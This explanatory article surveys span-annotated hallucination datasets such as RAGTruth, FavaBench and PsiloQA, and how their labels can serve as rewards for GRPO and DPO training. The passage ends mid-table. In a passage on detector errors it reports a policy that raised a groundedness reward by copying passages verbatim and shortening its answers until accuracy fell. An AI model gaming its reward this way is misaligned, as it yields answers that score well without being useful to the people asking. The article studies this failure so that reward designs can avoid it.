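# Span-annotated hallucination datasets as a training signal for factuality rewards

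## What a span label is and how it can become a reward

A language model can write an answer that is correct except for one clause. Researchers call text a hallucination if it is false or if the source given to the model does not support it. Span-annotated datasets record the start and end positions of each hallucination in an answer, and sometimes the type of error, whereas many test sets record only whether an answer contains a hallucination. Researchers can use these annotations to train a detector, a model that marks hallucinations in new answers. The detector's marks can then guide the training of the model that writes the answers.

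Newer models still hallucinate. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Two months earlier, it reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model before it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These rates measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. They do not measure the share of all its answers that are wrong, or how closely it keeps to a document.

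### Faithful to a source, or true

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how much researchers differ in what they call a hallucination. A prompt includes the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while an open-domain question answering researcher might not, because it is true. The first is judging faithfulness, which is agreement with the source text supplied to the model, whether or not that text is right. The second is judging factuality, which is agreement with the world.

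The word "hallucination" originally described unfaithfulness to an input. Liu and colleagues recount that machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the input sentence, and that it widened to cover false statements in general as models became more capable. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave the definition that most span labels still follow: a summary is hallucinated if it contains a span that the input document does not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it garbles material from the document and extrinsic if it adds something from outside. An extrinsic hallucination can be true. For example, one of their articles covers the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly added "2016".

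Additions that happened to be true were rare. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The proportion is probably different today, because the summarizers dated from 2020 and the ones that started from pretrained models already had the largest share of true additions.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formally defines the two criteria, both of which apply to the separate claims in an answer. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it counts only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable claim that is false. The criteria agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer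 that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail attached. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra, founded in 1913", the answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual-correctness criterion.

A reward built on faithfulness labels will train a model not to add true statements that its source doesn't support. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt, the developer may want that. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) is a corpus of nearly 18,000 RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported text. It counts true but unsupported details as hallucinations, on the grounds that models often get detailed facts wrong when they write from memory, partly because the memory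 is out of date. It also tags the possibly true spans separately, so that users with other needs can drop them. Maynez and colleagues had instead accepted background knowledge in a summary as long as it was correct. The RAGTruth convention seems safer for answers drawn from documents, but on open questions it would teach a model to withhold correct information.

### One verdict per answer, or marked spans

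One of the RAGTruth questions is how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the retrieved passage, parents can check the baby's sex from 17 weeks, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer had the 17 weeks right but then advised scheduling a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Annotators marked those eleven words and classed them as an evident conflict with the source. The mistake is easy to miss, and a detector that only looked up the numbers would miss it, because the range 20 to 32 does appear in the passage, attached to a different claim.

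A response-level label for this answer records only that it contains a hallucination. The span label marks 58 characters and leaves the advice about 17 weeks unmarked. We can derive the response-level label by checking whether any span is marked, but that label doesn't show which characters were marked.

Scoring a detector's spans takes more care than scoring its yes-or-no verdicts, because a predicted span can overlap the labelled one in part. The usual measure, which Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, works on characters. Collect every character position inside a labelled span, and every position inside a predicted span. Then:

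precision = characters in both sets / characters predicted

recall = characters in both sets / characters labelled

span-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the label covers 60 characters, the prediction covers 40, and 30 characters lie in both, precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and recall is 30/60 = 0.50. Span-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a detector cannot make up for poor recall by marking only a few characters accurately.

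Span-F1 is sensitive to span boundaries. If a detector marks only "20 and 32" in the ultrasound answer, most readers would agree that it has found the error. Its precision is 1, but it has covered only 9 of the 58 labelled characters, so its recall is 0.16 and its span-F1 is 0.27. A low score can therefore mean that the detector missed errors or that its span boundaries differ from the labelled ones, and the score alone doesn't show which. Span-F1 is also undefined when an answer has no hallucination and the detector marks none, because the denominators of precision and recall are both zero. Su and colleagues, who use span-F1 as a reward, give that case a score of 1.

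### Learning from preferences

The standard method for steering a language model with human judgments has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards:

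probability that answer 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A gap of one point means answer 1 wins about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the generating model, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which keeps the policy's answers close to that data.

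An update needs to know whether a score is good for that prompt, as some prompts are simply harder than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, gets the comparison from the policy's own samples. It draws a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

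The advantage is the signed weight of the update. Positive values raise the probability of an answer and negative values lower it. If the reward is the share of sentences that the source supports, four sampled answers might score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean (0.8) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.19) gives advantages of roughly +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets its answer's advantage.

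The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With a yes-or-no reward and eight samples, a single wrong answer among seven right ones gets an advantage of −2.65, while each wrong answer in an even split gets −1.

Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. For each answer, it computes the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. The training loss falls as this log-ratio rises for the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues show that,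 under the Bradley–Terry assumption, minimizing this loss optimizes the same objective as the three-stage method, with the policy acting as an implicit reward model.

### What one score leaves out

Preference-based training, basic GRPO and DPO all rely on a judgment of the whole answer. This loses little information when the answer is short. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that for a long answer, a single number doesn't show which part was wrong or in what way, and that people struggle to compare two long answers with different mixes of faults.

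In the group of four answers above, the one that scored 0.5 gets −1.60 on every token, including those in the half that the source supports. The answer that scored 0.9 gets +0.53 on every token, so training also reinforces its unsupported sentences. Deciding which tokens to reward or penalize is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem.

The mismatch is worse when only a small part of an answer is wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured how much was wrong for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a benchmark of financial questions. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. At the average rate, a 200-token response has five or six hallucinated tokens, and a response-level penalty applies equally to the other 194 or so. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled responses included at least one with a hallucination.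 If all eight contain an error, a yes-or-no reward gives them the same score, so the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. These figures come from one model on questions dense with numbers, and other tasks will differ.

A response-level reward can still work. Correct sentences appear in both good and bad answers, so over many samples the rewards they receive partly offset the undeserved penalties, and the errors become easier to distinguish. But this is a slower and noisier way to locate errors than using span labels, which mark them directly.

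### From labels to a better model

People cannot mark every answer a model produces during training, so the usual first step is to train a detector on the answers they have marked. Su and colleagues train the detector with reinforcement learning, using span-F1 as the reward. Because the detector is the policy in their experiments, a rising reward means that it is marking answers better and does not show whether any generating model hallucinates less.

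The easiest way to use a detector is to leave the generating model unchanged. The system can draft several answers and return the one with the fewest marked spans, as Niu and colleagues did with pairs of answers from different models. Alternatively, a model can rewrite the marked text. FAVA, as Liu and colleagues describe it, retrieves documents, detects errors against them and edits the errors out. Both methods add work for every question, and selection can't return an answer better than the best draft.

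Changing the model itself removes that ongoing overhead. One option is to rank sampled answers with the detector, pair better ones with worse ones, and train on the pairs with DPO. The developer can inspect the pairs before training. But each pair still compares whole answers, so most of the detail in the span labels is lost unless the two answers differ only where the error was.

The other option is to run the detector, or a reward model trained on the same labels, during reinforcement learning. Training can combine its verdicts into one score per answer or use them to reward smaller parts of the answer. Wu and colleagues reward each sentence that has no factual errors, and Li and colleagues convert verdicts on claims into advantages for individual tokens.

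A detector's mistakes do the most damage when it scores the policy's outputs during training, because the policy keeps changing and drifts toward whatever the detector wrongly rewards. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, using as the reward the share of sentences that an automatic checker found supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The share of words copied verbatim from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The checker was mostly right that the copied sentences had support, so the policy could raise its reward by copying. DPO on pairs ranked by the same score also increased copying, but only to 53.4% of words.

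A reward model can also become outdated without any such shortcut, because the policy's answers no longer resemble the ones the reward model was trained on. One remedy, described in *DeepSeekMath*, is to keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's samples, with 10% of the older data mixed in.

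## RAGTruth: people marking unsupported text in retrieval-based answers

Before RAGTruth, Maynez and colleagues collected 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries by neural summarizers and one by a BBC journalist. Three trained annotators checked each summary, marked every span that the article did not support, and classed it as intrinsic (garbled from the article) or extrinsic (added from outside). All three agreed on at least one unsupported word in 73% to 79% of each summarizer's summaries and 77% of the journalists'. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of the machine summaries and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. The journalists' rate was high because the BBC's opening sentence, which served as the summary, often includes facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The summarizers were trained on such sentences, so their training examples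 also contained unsupported text.

Niu and colleagues extended span marking to answers that chat models write from supplied documents. Their dataset, RAGTruth, has about seven times as many responses as the BBC study, and its responses average 131 words.

### Building the corpus

The corpus starts from 2,965 inputs for three tasks. For question answering, Niu and colleagues sampled 989 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions paired with web passages. To make annotation easier, they used only questions about daily life and kept three passages for each. For data-to-text writing, where a model turns a structured record into prose, they took records of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp's open dataset. The records cover attributes such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, and come with up to three customer reviews. For summarization, they used 628 articles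 from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and 315 more recent ones from a news platform.

The prompts differed in how strictly they limited the model to the source. For questions, the model had to answer "strictly based on" the passages, and the prompt included a sentence to use if they did not contain the answer. For business overviews, the model had to use only the supplied data and make nothing up. For news, the only instruction was to write a summary within a word limit. The annotators applied the same standard to all three tasks, so they marked outside background in a summary even though the prompt did not exclude it.

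Six models from 2023 each wrote one response per input, giving 17,790 responses with no deliberately planted errors. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 (June 2023 versions), Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Meta's Llama-2-chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest compressed to 4-bit precision).

The annotators came from a professional vendor, earned $25 an hour, and had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Each labelling page showed them a source and all six responses to it. Two annotators independently marked every response, highlighting each unsupported span and giving it a type, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level. A later re-annotation disagreed with the original labels in 1,546 cases, according to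 *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026).

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, 150 per task, for testing detectors and left the rest for training. All six responses to an input are in the same split, so no test source appears in the training data. However, the training data includes responses from all six models, so the standard test does not measure how well a detector works on responses from a new model.

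### Four types and two flags

A span in RAGTruth is either a conflict, which contradicts or distorts the source, or baseless information, which adds something the source lacks. Each can be evident or subtle. An evident conflict is a direct contradiction that a reader can easily check, such as a wrong number. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often by swapping in a word with different implications. Evident baseless information is a made-up detail, while the subtle kind is an inference, an opinion or a common assumption that goes beyond the source. Niu and colleagues give these examples:

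| Type | Source | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 badly injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road | "The team airlifted 500 injured people" |
| Subtle conflict | A law denies protection to trademarks that are "immoral," "scandalous" or "disparaging" | "Disparaging" became "disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | The restaurant offers "takeout and delivery options" |
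| Subtle baseless information | The recipe says to stir in onions | The recipe says to stir in "cooked onions" |

The distinction between evident and subtle is less clear than the one between conflicts and additions. One customer review praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and a model wrote that happy hour ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues list this as subtle baseless information, although the invented hours seem to fit their definition of the evident kind, which is made-up detail. Cases like this would add some noise to a reward that penalizes evident errors more heavily than subtle ones.

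Two flags identify spans whose status depends on the application. The *implicit_true* flag marks additions that may be true, such as the name of a local officer. The *due_to_null* flag marks claims based on empty fields in the Yelp records. Models often treat an empty field as a "no", and might write that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field is empty. The records usually express a real negative as "False" or "No", so the annotators treated an empty field as unknown and marked the model's "no" as evident baseless information.

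### What the annotators marked

The annotators marked 14,289 spans in 7,664 responses, or 43.1% of all responses. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) converted the spans to labels on individual words. It found that 5.6% of words were labeled hallucinated and that the median span was five words long. The word after a hallucinated word was also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the word after a clean one. Itkin attributes this to models building on their own mistakes. That may be true, but people also tend to highlight phrases rather than single words, which would produce a high figure anyway.

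Data-to-text writing had the most errors, with 68.6% of responses affected, compared with 29.1% in question answering, 30.9% for the CNN/Daily Mail articles and 27.6% for the recent news. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the data-to-text errors to models mishandling the structured records, especially times and attributes. The task supplies about a third of the responses but 65% of the spans, so a detector trained on the whole corpus learns mostly from write-ups of restaurants and bars. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) excludes the task, and therefore most of the spans, because its input differs from natural text.

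Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering, so a detector that only looked for contradictions would miss most of the errors. A detector also has to recognize when the source doesn't mention something, which means checking the whole source and not just the most similar sentence.

The percentage of responses with at least one marked span varied widely between models, as the table below shows. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) is the source for the question-answering column, which covers 5,767 of the 5,934 answers. The other columns are calculated from Niu and colleagues' counts.

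| Model | All tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 4% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14% | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57% | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 51% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 40% | 93% | 65% |

Larger Llama-2 models made fewer errors in answers and summaries, but on business overviews the 13B model did worse than the 7B one. Much of GPT-4's 28% on the overviews comes from the rule about empty fields, which accounts for 209 of its 354 spans there. GPT-3.5-turbo has 384 spans on the same task, only slightly more than GPT-4, but without the *due_to_null* spans it has more than twice as many (315 to 145).

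Longer responses contained more errors. In question answering, the shortest third of responses had an average of 0.21 marked spans each and the longest third had 0.87. In data-to-text writing, the average rose from 1.20 to 1.69. This is partly because longer responses have more words that can be wrong. The longest data-to-text responses were roughly twice the length of the shortest but had only 1.4 times as many spans. These averages also pool all six models, so a wordy and error-prone model would produce the same pattern even if length were not the cause. Source length mattered only in summarization, where the average rose from 0.29 spans for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest.

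Errors in answers and summaries also tended to come towards the end. In the business overviews, a larger share fell in the first half, where models often got the business's attributes wrong.

### Natural errors, a fixed source and old models

Niu and colleagues wanted errors that models make in ordinary use. Many earlier datasets relied on synthetic errors, produced for example with prompts that conflict with common knowledge, and these can differ substantially from natural errors. Because RAGTruth contains natural errors, readers can see which ones these six models made on these tasks and how often. All six models received the same inputs, so differences in question difficulty do not affect the comparison between them.

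The fixed source makes the labels easier to check and to learn from. An annotator only has to check whether the record says a restaurant takes reservations, not whether it really does. A second annotator can check the decision against the same text. A detector can also receive everything the annotator saw, which it can't when annotators search the web for evidence and record only their verdict.

The same design means the labels don't show whether an answer is true. If a web passage is wrong and the model repeats the error, annotators have nothing to mark. If the passage is out of date and the model corrects it from memory, the annotators should mark the correction. Omissions aren't marked either, so a refusal has no marked spans even when the passages contain the answer. A reward based only on the number of marked spans would therefore favour short answers and refusals, and the figures on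 length suggest that cutting text is an easy way to reduce the count. Answers also got shorter in Pham and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded supported sentences. Developers who use such labels as a reward need to combine them with a measure of usefulness.

Another limit is the age of the models. The two OpenAI models produced only 1,018 of the marked spans, about 7%, and the four weaker models produced the rest. Those models' errors may not resemble the ones that stronger models make. Shen used embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning, to measure how similar each sentence of an answer was to the retrieved passages. For the Llama-2 models, hallucinated answers were on average less similar to the passages than clean ones, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B they were more similar. For example, when asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the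 keys, GPT-4 kept close to the passages' wording but added a step they did not support. Llama-2-13B, given the search phrase "do not turn off target tizen", brought up a SIM card that no passage mentioned.

This is weak evidence. The differences are small, and Shen's test set has 146 answers from GPT-4, of which only about six would contain a hallucination at GPT-4's overall rate. The clean divide between Llama-2 and the other models appears at just one of the five similarity thresholds Shen tried. But it seems plausible that a stronger model's errors are harder to distinguish from the source. If so, RAGTruth has few examples of the errors that a detector would most need to catch today.

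### Penalizing statements that may be true

The decision to mark true but unsupported statements affects question answering most. Across the corpus, 1,928 spans (13.5%) have the *implicit_true* flag. The share is 29% in question answering, 10% in data-to-text writing and 8% in summarization. If a reward penalized every marked span equally, nearly three in ten of the penalties in question answering would fall on statements that may be correct.

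Training a policy to keep to its retrieved passages makes sense for, say, a legal research tool, whose users need to trace every statement to a document. But the policy's accuracy then depends on the retrieval. Faithful answers will mostly be true when the passages are good, but the reward would favour repeating a poor passage's mistakes over correcting them.

The rule is hardest to defend for small inferences. A cook who reads "stir in onions" in a recipe for mashed potatoes may well assume that the onions should be cooked, so a model that adds "cooked" might be helping. *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), a post from Singapore Management University, discusses how such common-sense assumptions blur the line between helpful inference and fabrication. Under RAGTruth's rule, the addition is a fabrication, and a reward that ignored the types would penalize it as heavily as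 an invented airlift. Setting smaller penalties for the subtle types would help, though the happy-hour example shows that they also include plain inventions.

Dropping the flagged spans makes the labels more lenient, but they still do not measure factuality. The flag means that a statement may be true, and Niu and colleagues describe no step in which annotators checked whether it was. Some flagged statements are probably false, and some unflagged additions may be true.

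To reward true additions and penalize false ones, researchers need separate labels for support and for truth. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) provides both for the entities in a small set of 800 summaries, which the model BART wrote from articles in the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues used. Annotators marked whether each entity was hallucinated and whether it was factual, so a correct year that the article omits is distinguishable from a wrong one. The dataset leaves out intrinsic errors and covers only entities, so it would not help with unsupported claims such as a model's statement that a couple in one RAGTruth article "later reconciled" after their divorce.

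## FAVA and other corpora with inserted or machine-labelled errors

RAGTruth's annotators could check every statement against a fixed source, but people often ask questions without supplying one, and the model answers from memory. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) covers that setting. It introduces FavaBench, a test set in which people marked errors in real model outputs, and FAVA, a detector trained on errors that language models inserted on request. It defines hallucinations as "factual errors or unverified statements given external world knowledge". In practice, world knowledge means the web documents that a search ranks as most relevant. This definition is closer to factuality than RAGTruth's, although a true statement still counts as a hallucination if the search finds no evidence for it.

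### Six types of error

After a pilot annotation with nine language-processing experts, Mishra and colleagues settled on six types. They illustrate them with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi:

| Type | Example | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Messi was born on June 12, 1987 | One name, date or similar detail is false | Change "12" to "24" |
| Relation | Messi acquired PSG | A verb, preposition or adjective is false | Change "acquired" to "was acquired by" |
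| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | The evidence contradicts the whole statement | Delete |
| Invented | Messi is known for his famous airplane kick | The thing does not exist | Delete |
| Subjective | Messi is the best soccer player in the world | It is an opinion | Delete |
| Unverifiable | When free, Messi enjoys singing for his family | No document confirms or refutes it | Delete |

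Entity and relation errors are usually a few words long, and changing those words makes the sentence true. The other types can take up a whole sentence, and Mishra and colleagues say that a strictly factual answer should leave them out. The division isn't exact, since a contradictory sentence is defined as one that no small edit can repair, but the example in the table becomes true if you delete "never". FavaBench's annotators also found the types hard to tell apart. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but 60.3% on the exact type.

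For a reward, how an error should be corrected matters more than what its type is called. A penalty for an entity error should fall on the wrong date and spare the rest of the sentence, whereas a penalty for an invented airplane kick should discourage the whole claim. Subjective and unverifiable statements are harder to handle because they need not be false. To mark a statement as unverifiable, annotators had to list the ten web pages they had checked, and a true detail about someone's private life could easily be missing from all ten. Penalizing such statements raises the same problem as penalizing RAGTruth's true but unsupported additions, and the label also depends on how well the annotator searched.

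### Human labels for testing, synthetic errors for training

FavaBench starts from 200 questions and instructions. Mishra and colleagues took 50 from each of two public collections of prompts, wrote 50 themselves and generated 50 from a database of facts. ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) and the 7B and 70B sizes of Llama-2-chat each answered all 200, for a total of 600 responses. Twenty students, each with 45 minutes of training, marked the errors, chose a type for each and corrected the entity and relation errors. Two students annotated each response. At least one hallucination appeared in 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses, 64.9% of the 70B model's and 70.2% of the 7B model's. The released test data has 902 annotated passages.

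FAVA's 35,074 training examples are separate from these. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the errors in them on instruction, and no person labelled them.

Some later work confuses the two datasets. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes FavaBench as human-annotated but lists it in a table of datasets as synthetic text with automatic labels. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how detection benchmarks differ, also classes it as synthetic. A reader who relied on either classification would wrongly attribute a detector's poor results on FavaBench to artificial test data, when the detector had missed errors that models really made.

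### From a Wikipedia passage to a training example

About 30,000 of the training examples began as Wikipedia passages and 5,000 as question–answer pairs. ChatGPT rewrote each passage in a randomly chosen genre, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message, using only the information in the passage. FAVA was therefore trained on varied styles, and every text still had a trusted source.

ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, tagging each change and keeping the earlier errors. ChatGPT inserted the entity, relation, contradictory and subjective errors, and GPT-4 inserted the invented and unverifiable ones. The Wikipedia passages averaged 3.1 errors and the question–answer pairs 1.4.

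One of the original sentences states that the knapsack problem is "a problem in combinatorial optimization" whose goal is to choose items that maximize total value within a weight limit. The model inserted two entity errors. It changed "combinatorial optimization" to "sequential search" and "value" to "weight", tagging the original words as deleted and the new ones as added. The pipeline then turned this record of damage into a record of repair:

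- **Input:** the damaged sentence with no tags, according to which the knapsack problem belongs to sequential search and the goal is to maximize total weight.
- **Target:** the same sentence with "sequential search" tagged as an entity error to delete and "combinatorial optimization" as its replacement, and likewise for "weight" and "value".

For error types that call for deletion, the inserting model added new text. For example, it added a sentence saying that the arcade game *Solvalou* received a "Shooting Star Award" in 2020, and the target tags that sentence for removal. A filter removed examples in which the model had changed the text without tagging the change. FAVA was then trained to generate the target from the input, together with the original Wikipedia passage and four related paragraphs in random order.

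Because the pipeline inserts each error, its location is known without further annotation. The method also produces pairs of passages that differ only at the errors, which DPO needs to preserve the detail in span labels. The drawback is that the policy being trained wrote neither passage.

The realism of the inserted errors is less certain. Mishra and colleagues had people score 50 examples from 0 to 2, where 1 means that at least half of the inserted errors met the standard and 2 means that all of them did. The average score was 1.66 for following the type definitions and 1.36 for realism. Examples made by asking for all the errors in a single prompt scored lower, at 1.1 and 0.9. Some insertions are plainly mechanical. In the *Solvalou* passage, the inserting model changed "Multiplayer" to "Singleplayer" in the name of a games console, the 3DO Interactive Multiplayer, which a model with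 partial knowledge of the console would be unlikely to do.

The supposedly correct text can also contain errors. ChatGPT turned one passage into a brochure that calls a family of fungi "a wonder to behold", and FAVA counts subjective statements like this as errors. The targets mark only inserted errors, so an example built on this brochure would teach FAVA to leave that sentence unmarked.

The mix of types is artificial by design. Mishra and colleagues report that entity errors make up 48.3% of the errors in FavaBench, contradictory sentences 18.1% and invented statements 14.1%. In the synthetic data, every type has a share between 14% and 21%. An appendix to the same paper gives a very different breakdown of the human annotations, so the natural mix is itself uncertain:

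| Type | Llama-2-70B responses | Human annotations, appendix | Synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 55.7% | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| Relation | 2.8% | 2.0% | 19.9% |
| Contradictory sentence | 19.9% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| Invented | 9.5% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Subjective | 5.8% | 20.2% | 14.1% |
| Unverifiable | 6.3% | 40.3% | 14.9% |

Whichever breakdown is right, the synthetic data has too many relation errors. They make up 19.9% of its errors, compared with 4.7% in ChatGPT's responses and 2.8% in the 70B model's. An even mix of error types gives a detector enough examples of the rare ones to learn from, but it probably also makes the detector predict them too often and flag correct verbs and prepositions as errors.

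### Who makes the error and who labels it

In FAVA's pipeline, one model inserts each error and labels it in the same step. Several newer datasets use natural errors and automate only the labelling.

To build PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues had GPT-4o read Wikipedia passages and write three questions of varying difficulty about each, with answers. Other language models, 24 in all, then answered the questions without seeing the passage, so they often got facts wrong. Finally, GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and its own reference answer and marked the words that conflicted. In one example, the passage gives 1987 as the year Japan Airlines became fully private, a model answers 1989, and GPT-4o marks "1989". Automatic filters removed malformed labels, refusals, and questions that were subjective or made no sense without the passage. About 70,000 answers in 14 languages remain, with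 nearly 23,000 in English and only about 1,500 in German. Most have a single marked span of fewer than five words.

The errors are real but were produced under contrived conditions. Belikova and Rykov call such data "semi-natural" and warn that it overrepresents the failures that the set-up provokes. PsiloQA's models were given no passage, so the dataset has few examples of a model misreporting a document it was given, which is the error a RAG detector most needs to catch. GPT-4o also writes the questions, the reference answers and the labels, so any blind spot it has could affect all three. Rykov and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 English examples against those of three human annotators. They measured overlap as the number of characters marked in both sets of labels divided by the number marked in either. GPT-4o's overlap with the combined human labels was 71.0%, not far below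 the 76.8% average between pairs of annotators. The check did not cover the other 13 languages.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, which applies machine labels to mathematics. There is no source document, and "hallucination" means a mistake in the reasoning, such as a false intermediate result. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem, and four other models mark the mistakes by quoting them. Only 64% of the quotations match the solution exactly, often because the models misquote it slightly, so one of the four, o4-mini, corrects them, which raises the share to about 98%. Each token then gets a score between 0 and 1, a weighted average of the four models' marks. Min and colleagues chose the weights to match labels by two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, which they also used to label the test set.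 Tuning the weights raised the combined labels' F1 against the stronger models' labels from 60 to 78.

Labels for mathematics can be checked against the problem's final answer, which open-ended text doesn't have. If a solution reaches the wrong answer but none of the four models has marked a mistake, the labels must be incomplete, so Min and colleagues drop the example. About 49,000 examples remain. Human raters scored a sample of the labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code, though the raters had help from another language model.

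Other recent datasets use inserted errors, as FAVA does. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 74,285 examples based on code, the output of developers' tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages, and about half contain an error. The code examples start from fixes that programmers made to real software projects. The others start from a short answer, usually one that the language model Qwen 3.6 wrote from the evidence. To insert an error, a model (Gemma 4 for code, Qwen 3.6 elsewhere) proposes a small replacement, such as a method name that does not exist, and a program applies it and records the exact characters that changed. In one line of code, the label covers only the made-up name "set_active_device".

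Checks discard about half of the attempted code edits. An edit fails if it changes too much of the answer, if the new text contains a giveaway word such as "incorrect", or if a name meant to be made up appears in the evidence. Kovács and colleagues also add definitions of the functions that a correct answer mentions, because otherwise a detector could not tell a real function it hasn't seen from an invented one. They reviewed all 2,038 code test examples with help from a language model, removed 23 and tightened 235 span boundaries. The training labels and the other test labels had only automatic checks.

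Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, cover the widest range of errors, with 11 categories. Seven concern faithfulness:

- doing a different task from the one requested
- breaking a requirement such as length or format
- contradicting the input
- adding baseless information
- omitting information
- contradicting another part of the output
- repetition or incoherence

The other four concern factuality:

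- recalling a fact wrongly
- drawing a wrong inference from facts
- making up an entity
- making up a claim about a real entity

The list goes well beyond what most people would call hallucination, and some of the errors on it are hard to label as spans. An omission, for instance, has no words to mark. Mishra and colleagues had objected to earlier taxonomies for including errors that can't be traced to a particular span.

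GPT-4o inserted the errors into correct outputs from tasks such as summarization, dialogue and story writing, and marked the spans. It then checked the results against written criteria and rejected 17.7%. This yielded about 90,000 training examples, each with at most one marked span. To build a test set, Xu and colleagues checked 1,240 of the generated examples by hand, and only 66% met their criteria without changes. They corrected many of the others, but only for the test set. If the training data is similar, about a third of its inserted errors have a fault, such as the wrong category or a badly placed span.

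| Dataset | Who makes the error | Who labels it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
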